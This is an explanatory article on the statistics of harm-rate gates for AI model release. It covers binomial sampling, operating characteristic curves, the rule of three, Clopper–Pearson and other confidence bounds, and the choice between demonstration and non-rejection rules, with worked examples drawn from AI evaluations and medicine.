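# Statistical confidence in deciding whether a model clears a harm-rate threshold

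## What a harm-rate gate decides and how its verdict can be wrong

A harm-rate gate is a rule that passes or fails an AI model according to how often the model produces harmful outputs in a test. Developers use these gates to decide whether to release a model, and benchmark organisations use them to award safety grades. Each gate sets a limit that the model's harm rate must stay below. The model will answer far more prompts after release than in the test, so an unsafe model can pass by chance and a safe one can fail. The probabilities of these errors depend on the number of test prompts and on the rule, and a tester can calculate them before the test begins.

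Suppose the limit is 1%. A tester sends the model 299 prompts and collects one output for each. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or a second language model, then labels every output harmful or harmless. If all 299 are labeled harmless, the model passes; otherwise it fails. The tester uses 299 prompts because that is the smallest number at which a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes less than 5% of the time.

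Some AI developers and industry bodies have published harm-rate thresholds. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI, which develops the Grok models, made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI gave no number of queries and no confidence level, so an outsider could not tell whether 4 answers to 100 queries would have been enough to pass. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) no longer includes the figure and relies on acceptance criteria with a margin of security. The top grade in the *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a stricter limit of fewer than 0.1% violating responses. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, lays down procedures but, as MLCommons (2026) pointed out, does not specify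 the measurements that would show a model to be within an acceptable risk threshold.

### What the harm rate is a rate of

The harm rate is the probability that a model's output is harmful, for a stated distribution of prompts and a stated definition of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a single prompt, which can produce different answers because a language model picks its words partly at random. The harm probability is p = P(H = 1), where H is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. A gate usually covers many prompts, and its p is an average over them. Suppose nine prompts in ten carry a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer and the remaining tenth carry a 9.1% chance. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%. Without the difficult tenth, the same model would have a rate of 0.1%.

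A measured harm rate depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. The observed rate changes with how testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling protocol, even when the model stays the same.

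The test setting can change a model's harm rate enough to reverse the verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the model's programming interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a product places before the user's message), 94.67% of responses were harmless, a harm rate of 5.33%. On the claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, the harm rate was 0.47%. A gate with a 1% limit would fail the model when tested through the programming interface but pass the same weights when tested on the website.

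The definition of harm matters as much. Anthropic deliberately graded these responses conservatively. In one case, the model refused to name a dose for injection but then described how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this type discouraged drug use but still counted against the model because they included procedural detail. More lenient grading would have produced a lower rate. The unit of testing matters too. On suicide and self-harm, again without a system prompt, 0.70% of responses to single requests were harmful, while the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of longer simulated conversations. The conversations were graded with a different rubric, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, which is a good reason to specify the unit a gate uses.

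The measured harm rate can also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and got no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. With counts this small, part of the difference could be luck, but a test at a low temperature measures a different harm rate from the one users will encounter if the model is deployed at a higher temperature.

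### The true rate and the measured rate

Once all of that is fixed, the model has a single true harm rate, which is unknown. To calculate it exactly for even one prompt, a tester would have to add up the probabilities of every possible harmful answer, and the number of possible answers is roughly the model's vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length. The tester instead uses the measured rate, k/n, where k is the number of harmful outputs among the n outputs tested.

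In the running example, a passing model has a measured rate of zero, but its true rate is almost certainly higher. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Readers can judge how far a measured rate might be from the true one only if both k and n are public, and they seldom are. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both exact numbers for a harm rate.

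### The binomial model

The distance between the two rates follows from a standard piece of probability. Suppose there are n cases, each harmful with probability p, and that the outcome of one has no influence on another. Then the chance of exactly k harmful outputs is

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The product of the powers is the probability of one particular sequence with k harmful and n − k harmless outputs. The factor in front, "n choose k", is the number of such sequences.

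If a model with a true harm rate of 10% is tested on four prompts, the probability that all four outputs are harmless is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656. A single harmful output can be in any of four positions, each with probability 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729, so the probability of exactly one is 0.292. The probability of exactly two, which can be arranged in six ways, is 0.049, and the probability of three or four is less than 0.004. The measured rate would therefore be 0% in about two tests in three and 25% in most of the rest, and it could never be the correct 10%.

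With 299 prompts, the spread is narrower but still substantial. A model whose true harm rate is exactly 1% produces about three harmful outputs on average, but it has a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of producing none, a 15% chance of producing one, a 23% chance of producing two, and a 23% chance of producing three.

The formula holds even if some prompts are more dangerous than others. If the tester draws each prompt independently at random from the stated distribution and takes one output for it, every case has the same probability p of ending in harm, because nobody knows before the draw which prompt will come up. The formula does require independent draws and a judge who makes no mistakes. MLCommons lists three sources of uncertainty in its benchmark: the sampling of prompts, errors by the evaluator models, and variation in a system's responses to the same prompt. The binomial model accounts for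 the first and third if the draws are random, but not for evaluator errors.

### False passes and false fails

A gate's verdict is wrong if it passes a model whose true harm rate is at or above the limit (a false pass) or fails a model whose true harm rate is below it (a false fail).

Long before AI developers faced this problem, factory inspectors had to accept or reject a whole shipment after checking a few items from it. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the most common scheme, the (n, c) plan, in which inspectors check n items and reject the lot if more than c are defective. The gate in the running example is a (299, 0) plan. NIST calls the chance of accepting a lot at a defect level the consumer would find unacceptable the "consumer's risk", and the chance of rejecting a lot of acceptable quality the "producer's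 risk", each named for the party that the error harms.

The comparison carries over, except that the two errors affect different groups of people. A false fail takes up the developer's time and money, and users wait longer for a model that was fine. A false pass harms users and also people who never used the model but are hurt by someone using it. The developer, who often designs the gate, is affected by a false fail immediately but may be affected by a false pass only later or never.

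### The operating characteristic curve

The operating characteristic curve shows both errors at once by plotting the chance of passing against the true harm rate. The ideal curve would be a step, with a 100% chance of passing everywhere below the limit and 0% from the limit upwards. No sample can achieve that, because models with true harm rates of 0.99% and 1.01% produce practically the same test results.

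For the rule "no harmful output in 299 prompts", the height of the curve at harm rate p is (1 − p)²⁹⁹, the probability that the model passes. It is 100% for a model that is never harmful and falls steeply as p rises. The table compares this rule with two other plans.

| True harm rate | 299 prompts, none harmful | 299 prompts, at most 2 harmful | 3,000 prompts, at most 20 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
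| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 81% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 42% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 6% | under 0.1% |

The running gate rarely passes unsafe models, but it also fails many safe ones. A model with a harm rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, fails nearly half the time, and one at 0.5% fails more than three times in four. If the gate tolerates two harmful outputs, most of these models pass, but a model at exactly 1% then passes 42% of the time. With 299 prompts, changing the tolerated count reduces one error only by increasing the other. The plan with 3,000 prompts comes closer to the step and makes both errors less often.

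Because every curve slopes, a single limit can't fully describe what a gate should do. Factory inspectors set two rates, a good level that should nearly always pass and a bad level that should nearly always fail, and accept either verdict in between. If the good level is 0.1% and the bad level is 1%, the gate in the running example has a 5% chance of passing a model at the bad level (the consumer's risk) and a 26% chance of failing one at the good level (the producer's risk). NIST gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for each risk, so this gate's producer's risk is high by factory standards.

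Whether a given chance of passing is good or bad also depends on the harm-rate limit. Kaur computes the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful output, which the paper calls "false certification". For AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, this probability is 0.5% at a true rate of 1% and 59.4% at a true rate of 0.1%. If the limit is 0.1%, 59.4% is an alarmingly high chance of a false pass. If the limit is 1%, it is the chance that a safe model correctly passes, and a higher figure would be better.

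### The vocabulary of testing

Statisticians have their own words for these quantities. A hypothesis test is a procedure for choosing between two statements about the true rate on the basis of a sample. The null hypothesis is the statement that the tester keeps unless the results would be improbable if it were true. In the running gate the null hypothesis is "the harm rate is 1% or more", and a pass means that the tester has rejected it. (A gate can also start from the opposite statement, and the burden of proof then changes sides.)

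The significance level is the largest chance the tester will accept of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Here that error is a false pass, and its probability is greatest at a true harm rate of exactly 1%, where it is just under 5%. Power is the chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis, which for this gate is the chance that a safe model passes. Power is 74% at a true harm rate of 0.1% but 55% at 0.2%, so a power figure means little without the rate it assumes.

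A benchmark can be large enough to check one model against a harm-rate threshold but too small to compare two models. Kaur calculates that AdvBench's 520 prompts give only 22.6% power to detect the difference between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%. The same prompts are more than enough to rule out a 1% harm rate in a single model if none of its outputs is harmful.

The confidence level is 100% minus the significance level, so 95% here. The tester uses the results to compute a 95% upper confidence bound, which is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. A model passes the running gate exactly when this bound is below 1%.

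When a model passes at 95% confidence, the 95% describes how the procedure performs over many tests. It is easy to misread as the probability that this particular model is safe, but that probability also depends on how likely the model was to be safe before anyone tested it. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such misreadings, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) concede that no interpretation of these concepts is at once "simple, intuitive, correct, and foolproof".

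The share of passing models that are unsafe depends on the mix of models tested, even when the gate, the limit and the confidence level stay the same. If 900 of 1,000 models are unsafe, with a harm rate of 1%, and 100 are safe, with a rate of 0.1%, about 45 unsafe models and 74 safe ones pass, so 38% of the models that pass are unsafe. If 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe, about 5 unsafe models and 667 safe ones pass, so fewer than 1% of the models that pass are unsafe.

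Acting on the probability that a model is unsafe requires a starting belief and a judgment of how bad each of the two errors would be. Kaur's rule is to deploy only if the probability that the model is unsafe, times the loss from releasing an unsafe model, is no more than the probability that it is safe, times the loss from a needless delay. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay would need odds of at least 100 to 1 that the model is safe. If the regulator starts with even odds between an unsafe rate of 1% and a safe rate of 0.1%, 299 prompts without a harmful output bring the odds of safety to about 15 to 1. The model has passed at 95% confidence, but this regulator should still hold it back. If the safe rate is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the two rates are harder to tell apart, and Kaur calculates that reaching 100 to 1 takes 915 prompts without a harmful output.

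## Upper confidence bounds when harmful outputs are few or absent

A model that passes the running gate has produced 299 harmless outputs. These make a high harm rate implausible, but they don't prove that the rate is zero. The upper confidence bound quantifies how high the true rate could still be.

### When no output is harmful

A model with a true rate of 5% would produce 299 harmless outputs in a row only about once in 5 million tests, so the tester can rule that rate out. The 95% bound is the rate p at which the probability of n harmless outputs in a row is exactly 5%:

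$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), so the bound is

$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 299 prompts this is 0.997%, just under the gate's 1% limit. For 298 it is 1.0002%, just over.

A shortcut avoids the root. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 2.996, and rounding gives

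$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through a damaged blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

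Both approximations raise the result, so 3/n is always slightly higher than the exact bound. Eypasch and colleagues recommend 3/n for n above 30. It is 7.8% too high at n = 20 and about 2% too high at n = 80, according to Browne and Eddings (2002), *Letters to the Editor*. At n = 299 it is only 0.6% too high, but that changes the verdict of the running gate because 3/299 is 1.003%, just above the 1% threshold. A gate should therefore use the exact formula, which is also easy to get wrong. Browne's letter gives it with 0.95 in place of 0.05, and a reply printed below the letter corrects the error. With 299 prompts, the wrong version gives a bound of 0.017%, about 58 times too low.

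Kaur works out the bound for two benchmark sizes. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If it produces none in 2,100, the bound is 0.14%, or about 1 in 701. The larger benchmark is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so it is a better example of the arithmetic than of harm testing. Both results would meet a 1% limit, but not the 0.1% limit that MLCommons sets for its top grade.

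An upper bound on the harm rate does not limit the number of harmful outputs in the next test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise people who extend the rule to claim that 3 is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. If a model's true rate equalled the running gate's bound of 0.997%, another 299 prompts would produce more than three harmful outputs about 35% of the time.

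In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, İşcan (2026) tested software that checks a small language model's proposals for setting up industrial sensors and releases only those it can derive from the written requirements. İşcan set a 5% limit on the rate of wrong releases before building the benchmark. None of the 83 releases on the benchmark was wrong, which gives an upper bound of 3.54%. On new tasks outside the benchmark, the software made one wrong release in 146. That is compatible with the bound, since a true rate of 3.54% would have produced about five.

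### When a few outputs are harmful

The same reasoning works when the test turns up k harmful outputs. The tester looks for the harm rate at which a result this good or better, meaning k or fewer harmful outputs, has a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The solution is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1934. Many authors call it the "exact" bound because it uses the binomial distribution itself and no approximation to it. When k is 0, the sum has a single term and the equation is the one already solved. For larger k there is no such simple solution, but Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives a form that any statistical package can evaluate:

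$$p_U = B(0.95;\;k+1,\;n-k)$$

B is the value with 95% of a beta distribution below it, called the distribution's 0.95 quantile. Beta distributions cover the numbers from 0 to 1, and their shape depends on two parameters, here k + 1 and n − k. In a spreadsheet, B is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

The beta distribution arises from a link between counting random numbers and sorting them. Suppose a computer draws n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The count of numbers below p has the same distribution as the number of harmful outputs at harm rate p. At most k numbers fall below p if and only if the (k + 1)th smallest is at least p, and the (k + 1)th smallest of n such numbers follows exactly this beta distribution.

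With 500 prompts, the bounds are as follows.

| Harmful outputs in 500 | Measured rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.54% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.82% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.09% |

A model with one harmful output in 500 would therefore pass a gate that requires the bound to be below a 1% limit. A model with two would fail, even though its measured rate is less than half the limit. The bound is nearly five times the measured rate with one harmful output and about twice the measured rate with five.

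The 95% guarantee follows from the equation. The bound falls below the true rate only when the model had less than a 5% chance of producing the observed number of harmful outputs or fewer. This happens in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true rate. The share is often smaller than 5% because counts are whole numbers, so the probabilities move in jumps. For example, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce at most one harmful output in 500 prompts 4.0% of the time and at most two 12.3% of the time, so no cut-off gives exactly 5%.

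The upper bound depends on the number of tests as well as the number of failures. In İşcan's experiment, one wrong release in 146 gives a bound of 3.2%, which is lower than the 3.5% bound from 83 releases with no errors.

Software usually reports a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper end, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound. With no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, that bound is 0.71% instead of 0.57%. With none in 299 prompts, it is 1.23%, and the model would fail the running gate. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) explains that the upper end of a two-sided interval at confidence 1 − 2α is a one-sided bound at confidence 1 − α. A tester who wants the 95% bound should therefore ask the software for a 90% interval.

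### Why the usual normal interval fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks replaces the binomial distribution with the bell-shaped normal distribution. It takes the measured rate p̂ = k/n and adds and subtracts a margin:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If no output is harmful, p̂ and the margin are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A gate that used this interval would clear a model after a single harmless answer. The bootstrap, a popular method that recalculates the rate on thousands of random resamples of the results, gives the same interval because every resample contains only harmless outputs.

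The interval is still unreliable when there are only a few harmful outputs. With one to three in 500, its lower end is below zero. For an upper bound alone, the tester replaces 1.96 with 1.645, and two harmful outputs in 500 then give a bound of 0.86% instead of the exact 1.25%. The model would therefore pass a gate with a 1% limit. Under this rule, which is meant to limit false passes to 5%, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass 12% of the time.

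Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem for language-model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the basis for the normal approximation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also contained it less than 95% of the time, and both intervals missed it more often on smaller test sets.

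The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it can be much larger near 0, where harm rates lie. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the 95% normal interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because, with 592 cases, the interval for one harmful output ends just below 0.5%, and exactly one harmful output occurs in 15% of tests. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate lie entirely below it, so they make the model look safer than it is.

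Coverage (the share of tests in which the interval contains the true rate) improves only slowly as the sample grows. At the same true rate, it is still only 89.8% with 1,876 cases. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of examples. This is reasonable for accuracy scores but too lenient for rare harms, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the expected number of harmful outputs. At a rate of 0.5%, that number is only ten for a benchmark of 2,000 prompts. Some textbooks require an expected count of at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition without knowing the true rate, and that coverage can be poor even when it holds.

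### Wilson, Jeffreys and other alternatives

The Wilson bound also uses the normal distribution but repairs its worst fault. To judge whether a candidate rate p fits the data, it uses the spread of results that p itself would produce, where the textbook interval uses the spread at the measured rate. Since p is above zero, the spread is too. With z = 1.645, the one-sided bound is

$$p_U=\frac{k+\frac{z^2}{2}+z\sqrt{k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)+\frac{z^2}{4}}}{n+z^2}$$

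With no harmful outputs, it is close to 2.7/n.

Bayesian bounds start from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about the harm rate before the test. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the updated distribution after k harmful outputs in n is another beta distribution, with parameters k + a and n − k + b. The 0.95 quantile of this updated distribution is the upper bound. A tester who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which a confidence bound doesn't justify. Testers who want to assume little commonly use the uniform prior (a = b = 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, or the Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1.

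The table applies the five methods to the same results. The last two columns show the fewest prompts needed to bring the bound below 1% when no output is harmful, and how often a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass a test of that size.

| Method | 0 of 500 | 2 of 500 | 5 of 500 | Fewest clean prompts for a bound below 1% | Chance that a model at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.60% | 1.25% | 2.09% | 299 | just under 5% |
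| Uniform prior | 0.60% | 1.25% | 2.09% | 298 | just over 5% |
| Wilson | 0.54% | 1.20% | 2.04% | 268 | 6.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.38% | 1.10% | 1.96% | 191 | 14.7% |
| Normal | 0% | 0.86% | 1.73% | 1 | 99% |

The uniform prior agrees almost perfectly with Clopper–Pearson because its upper bound for n outputs is the Clopper–Pearson bound with one more harmless output, for n + 1 in total. The other methods give smaller upper bounds, especially when no output is harmful. Tuyl and colleagues found that Clopper–Pearson is the only popular non-Bayesian method that leads to the rule of three, and that among the usual uninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule.

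With 500 prompts and a 1% limit, the first four methods all pass a model with one harmful output and fail a model with two. The choice of method matters when a result is close to the boundary or when a developer can choose the method after seeing the data. With the same limit, a developer with 200 harmless outputs would pass with the Jeffreys prior but fail with any of the three methods above it in the table.

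The choice of prior can change the bound even more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible in medical scans. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients. If a doctor expects about the same rate for the new agent and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%, the Bayesian bound after the same 167 patients is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

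An AI developer could argue the same way from an earlier model's record. The argument is sound if the new model resembles the old one, but the bound then depends largely on that resemblance, which the test was partly meant to check. A regulator who doesn't share the developer's prior has no reason to accept the bound.

### Whether exact bounds are too cautious

Many statisticians advise against Clopper–Pearson for general use. Bowyer and colleagues call it overly conservative and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they recommend an interval that adds about two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula. Thulin calculated that exactness makes a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval wider than its main alternatives by about 1/n on average. With 500 prompts, that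 is 0.2 percentage points, which is a lot when the limit is 1%.

These recommendations mostly come from judging two-sided intervals by their average coverage over many possible true rates. That standard is sensible for a researcher who estimates many different quantities and wants the error bars to be right on average. But a gate must control the chance of passing a model whose harm rate is at the limit, and good average coverage doesn't compensate for a 14.7% chance of a false pass there.

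Part of the criticism also concerns the lower end of the interval, which a gate ignores. For rare harms, nearly all the difference in width between Clopper–Pearson and the uniform-prior interval that Bowyer and colleagues favour is at the lower end. An objection to Bayesian intervals also concerns the lower end. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) points out that they have zero coverage for some true rates. After 500 harmless outputs, for instance, the two-sided interval from a uniform prior starts at 0.005%, so it excludes a true rate of 0.001%, whereas an upper bound used alone never excludes a rate for being too low.

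Several critics of Clopper–Pearson make an exception that fits safety gates. The particle-physics paper considers it the wrong choice in most practical cases but the correct one when being conservative is essential. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) generally recommends the "mid-P" version, but says plain Clopper–Pearson may be better for comparing an observed rate with a fixed theoretical one under controlled conditions. Mid-P counts only half the probability of the observed result, which would lower the running gate's bound from 0.997% to 0.77%. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals, and adds that the binomial distribution is unusual in often describing the data accurately. That defence is weaker for AI tests, where prompts are often variations on one another, so even the exact bound can be too low.

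Winkler and colleagues object to reporting a cautious bound at all. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, on a test that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate, which implied a 1.8% chance that the child had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate implied a 5.3% chance, so the cautious bound had made the disorder seem less likely.

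The same can happen with harm rates. If a developer uses the upper bound for an old model as the baseline for a new one, that cautious estimate exaggerates the improvement. The objection is weaker for a gate that compares a single rate with a limit, because a higher bound can only make the gate harder to pass.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the natural default for a gate that must keep the chance of a false pass to at most 5% when a model's harm rate is at the limit, and Kaur recommends it for reporting red-team results. In the example above, the Wilson bound needs 31 fewer prompts, but its false-pass chance is 6.8%, slightly above 5%. Developers should choose the method before the test.

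### What a reader needs to compute a bound

An outside reader can compute the bound from two whole numbers, k and n, provided that both count the same thing. A percentage alone is not enough, because a published harm rate of 0.47% could come from 1 harmful output in 213, with a bound of 2.2%, or from 47 in 10,000, with a bound of 0.60%. With a 1% limit, the first model would fail and the second would pass. If a developer publishes a bound or an interval, readers also need its confidence level, its method and whether it is one-sided. They also need to know how many responses the tester drew per prompt and how closely the prompts are related, because the formulas assume independent cases.

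Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes all of this and many other items, such as the test's power and how often the same attacks succeed against a model known to be capable of the harm. According to the paper, developers already have most of the information the template requires. They do have k and n, but measuring the attacks' success rate against a model known to be capable of the harm requires a separate experiment.

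The nine disclosures in which Kaur found a single harm rate with exact counts came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included the GPT-4 technical report, the first Gemini report and the Llama 3 paper. None described how far the test cases depended on one another. The newest was Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the review doesn't show how developers report on their 2026 models.

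In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reports that the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The measured rate is 1.2%, and Kaur computes a two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The one-sided upper bound is 2.8%.

This result is still incomplete, because Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported how many prompts led to harmful output but not how many responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. If a single harmful response was enough to count against a prompt, the number of harmful responses could be from 4 to 20, which gives a measured rate from 0.24% to 1.22%.

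## Showing that a rate is below the limit versus failing to show that it is above

With a limit of 1%, a model with two harmful outputs in 500 passes if the gate uses the measured rate and fails if it uses the upper confidence bound. Choosing between them is partly a choice about whether the developer has to show that the harm rate is below the limit or the tester has to show that it is above.

### Three rules for the same results

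The point-estimate rule passes a model if its measured rate is below the limit. It ignores sampling error and has no null hypothesis, because it makes no default assumption about whether the true rate is above or below the limit.

The non-rejection rule passes a model unless the data show that its harm rate is above the limit. If the limit is 1%, the null hypothesis is that the rate is below 1%. The model fails only if a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of producing at least as many harmful outputs as the test found. A tester can also calculate the lower confidence bound, which lies at or below the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, and fail the model if this bound is above 1%.

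The demonstration rule, which the running gate uses, passes a model only if the upper confidence bound is below the limit. The null hypothesis is that the harm rate is 1% or more, so the model counts as unsafe until the data show otherwise. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) set up the certification of language models in the same way, so that a model is certified when the test rejects the hypothesis that its failure rate is at or above the tolerance.

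The table applies the three rules to four possible results from 500 prompts, again with a limit of 1%.

| Harmful outputs in 500 | Measured rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Point-estimate | Non-rejection | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.00% | 0.60% | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.16% | 1.54% | pass | pass | fail |
| 8 | 1.6% | 0.80% | 2.87% | fail | pass | fail |
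| 10 | 2.0% | 1.09% | 3.37% | fail | fail | fail |

With eight harmful outputs, the measured rate is 60% above the limit, yet the model passes under the non-rejection rule. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce eight or more harmful outputs 13% of the time, so chance could plausibly explain the result and the null hypothesis is not rejected.

With 500 prompts, a model passes the demonstration rule if it produces at most one harmful output, the point-estimate rule if it produces at most four, and the non-rejection rule if it produces at most nine. These cut-offs determine how often a model with a given true rate passes each rule.

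| True harm rate | Demonstration (at most 1) | Point-estimate (at most 4) | Non-rejection (at most 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 74% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 29% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 44% | 97% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 13% | 78% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | 3% | 46% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% |

The demonstration rule caps the chance of a false pass at 5%, and the non-rejection rule does the same for a false fail. Neither rule controls the other error. A model whose true harm rate is half the limit fails the demonstration rule 71% of the time, and a model whose true rate is twice the limit passes the non-rejection rule 46% of the time.

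The point-estimate rule controls neither error. A model exactly at the 1% limit passes 44% of the time, so the rule is equivalent to requiring evidence that the rate is below the limit, but with 56% confidence instead of 95%. Using more prompts would distinguish a 0.5% model from a 2% model more reliably, but a model exactly at the limit would still pass about half the time.

### What happens when the test is small

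The non-rejection rule becomes easier to pass as the test gets smaller. For a 1% limit, the next table shows the largest number of harmful outputs the rule allows and how often an unsafe model, with a true rate of 3%, passes it. The last column shows how often a safe model, with a true rate of 0.1%, passes the demonstration rule.

| Prompts | Most harmful outputs that pass under non-rejection | Chance that a 3% model passes under non-rejection | Chance that a 0.1% model passes under demonstration |
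|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 81% | 0% |
| 100 | 3 | 65% | 0% |
| 200 | 5 | 44% | 0% |
| 299 | 6 | 21% | 74% |
| 500 | 9 | 7% | 91% |

With 50 prompts, a model can produce two harmful outputs, a measured rate of 4%, and still pass a gate with a 1% limit. A model with a true rate of 3% passes 81% of the time. A developer who ran no test would always pass, since there would be no data to show a rate above the limit.

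Under the demonstration rule, a small test hurts the developer instead. With fewer than 299 prompts, even a model that is never harmful fails, because the upper bound can't get below 1%. A developer who wants a pass therefore has a reason to run a larger test.

The non-rejection rule also enforces a higher limit than the one it states. That limit depends on the number of prompts, so a developer who chooses the number also sets the limit. Two harmful outputs in 50 give an upper bound of 12.1%, so with 50 prompts, "pass unless the rate is shown to be above 1%" is the same rule as "pass if the rate is shown to be no higher than 12.1%". With 500 prompts, the second figure is 3.1%.

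### Absence of evidence and equivalence testing

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. In a clinical trial, the usual null hypothesis is that two treatments work equally well, and a trial that fails to reject it is often called "negative". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to this label because such trials usually show only a lack of evidence for a difference. They cited a review of 71 trials without a significant result, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments.

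One trial they discuss compared the drug octreotide with an injection procedure for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave the trial a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for if it existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points. A developer who clears a model because 50 prompts showed no significant excess of harm makes the same mistake.

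Failing to find something can still be evidence that it is absent if the search was large enough. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents report none, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. The rule of three quantifies the difference.

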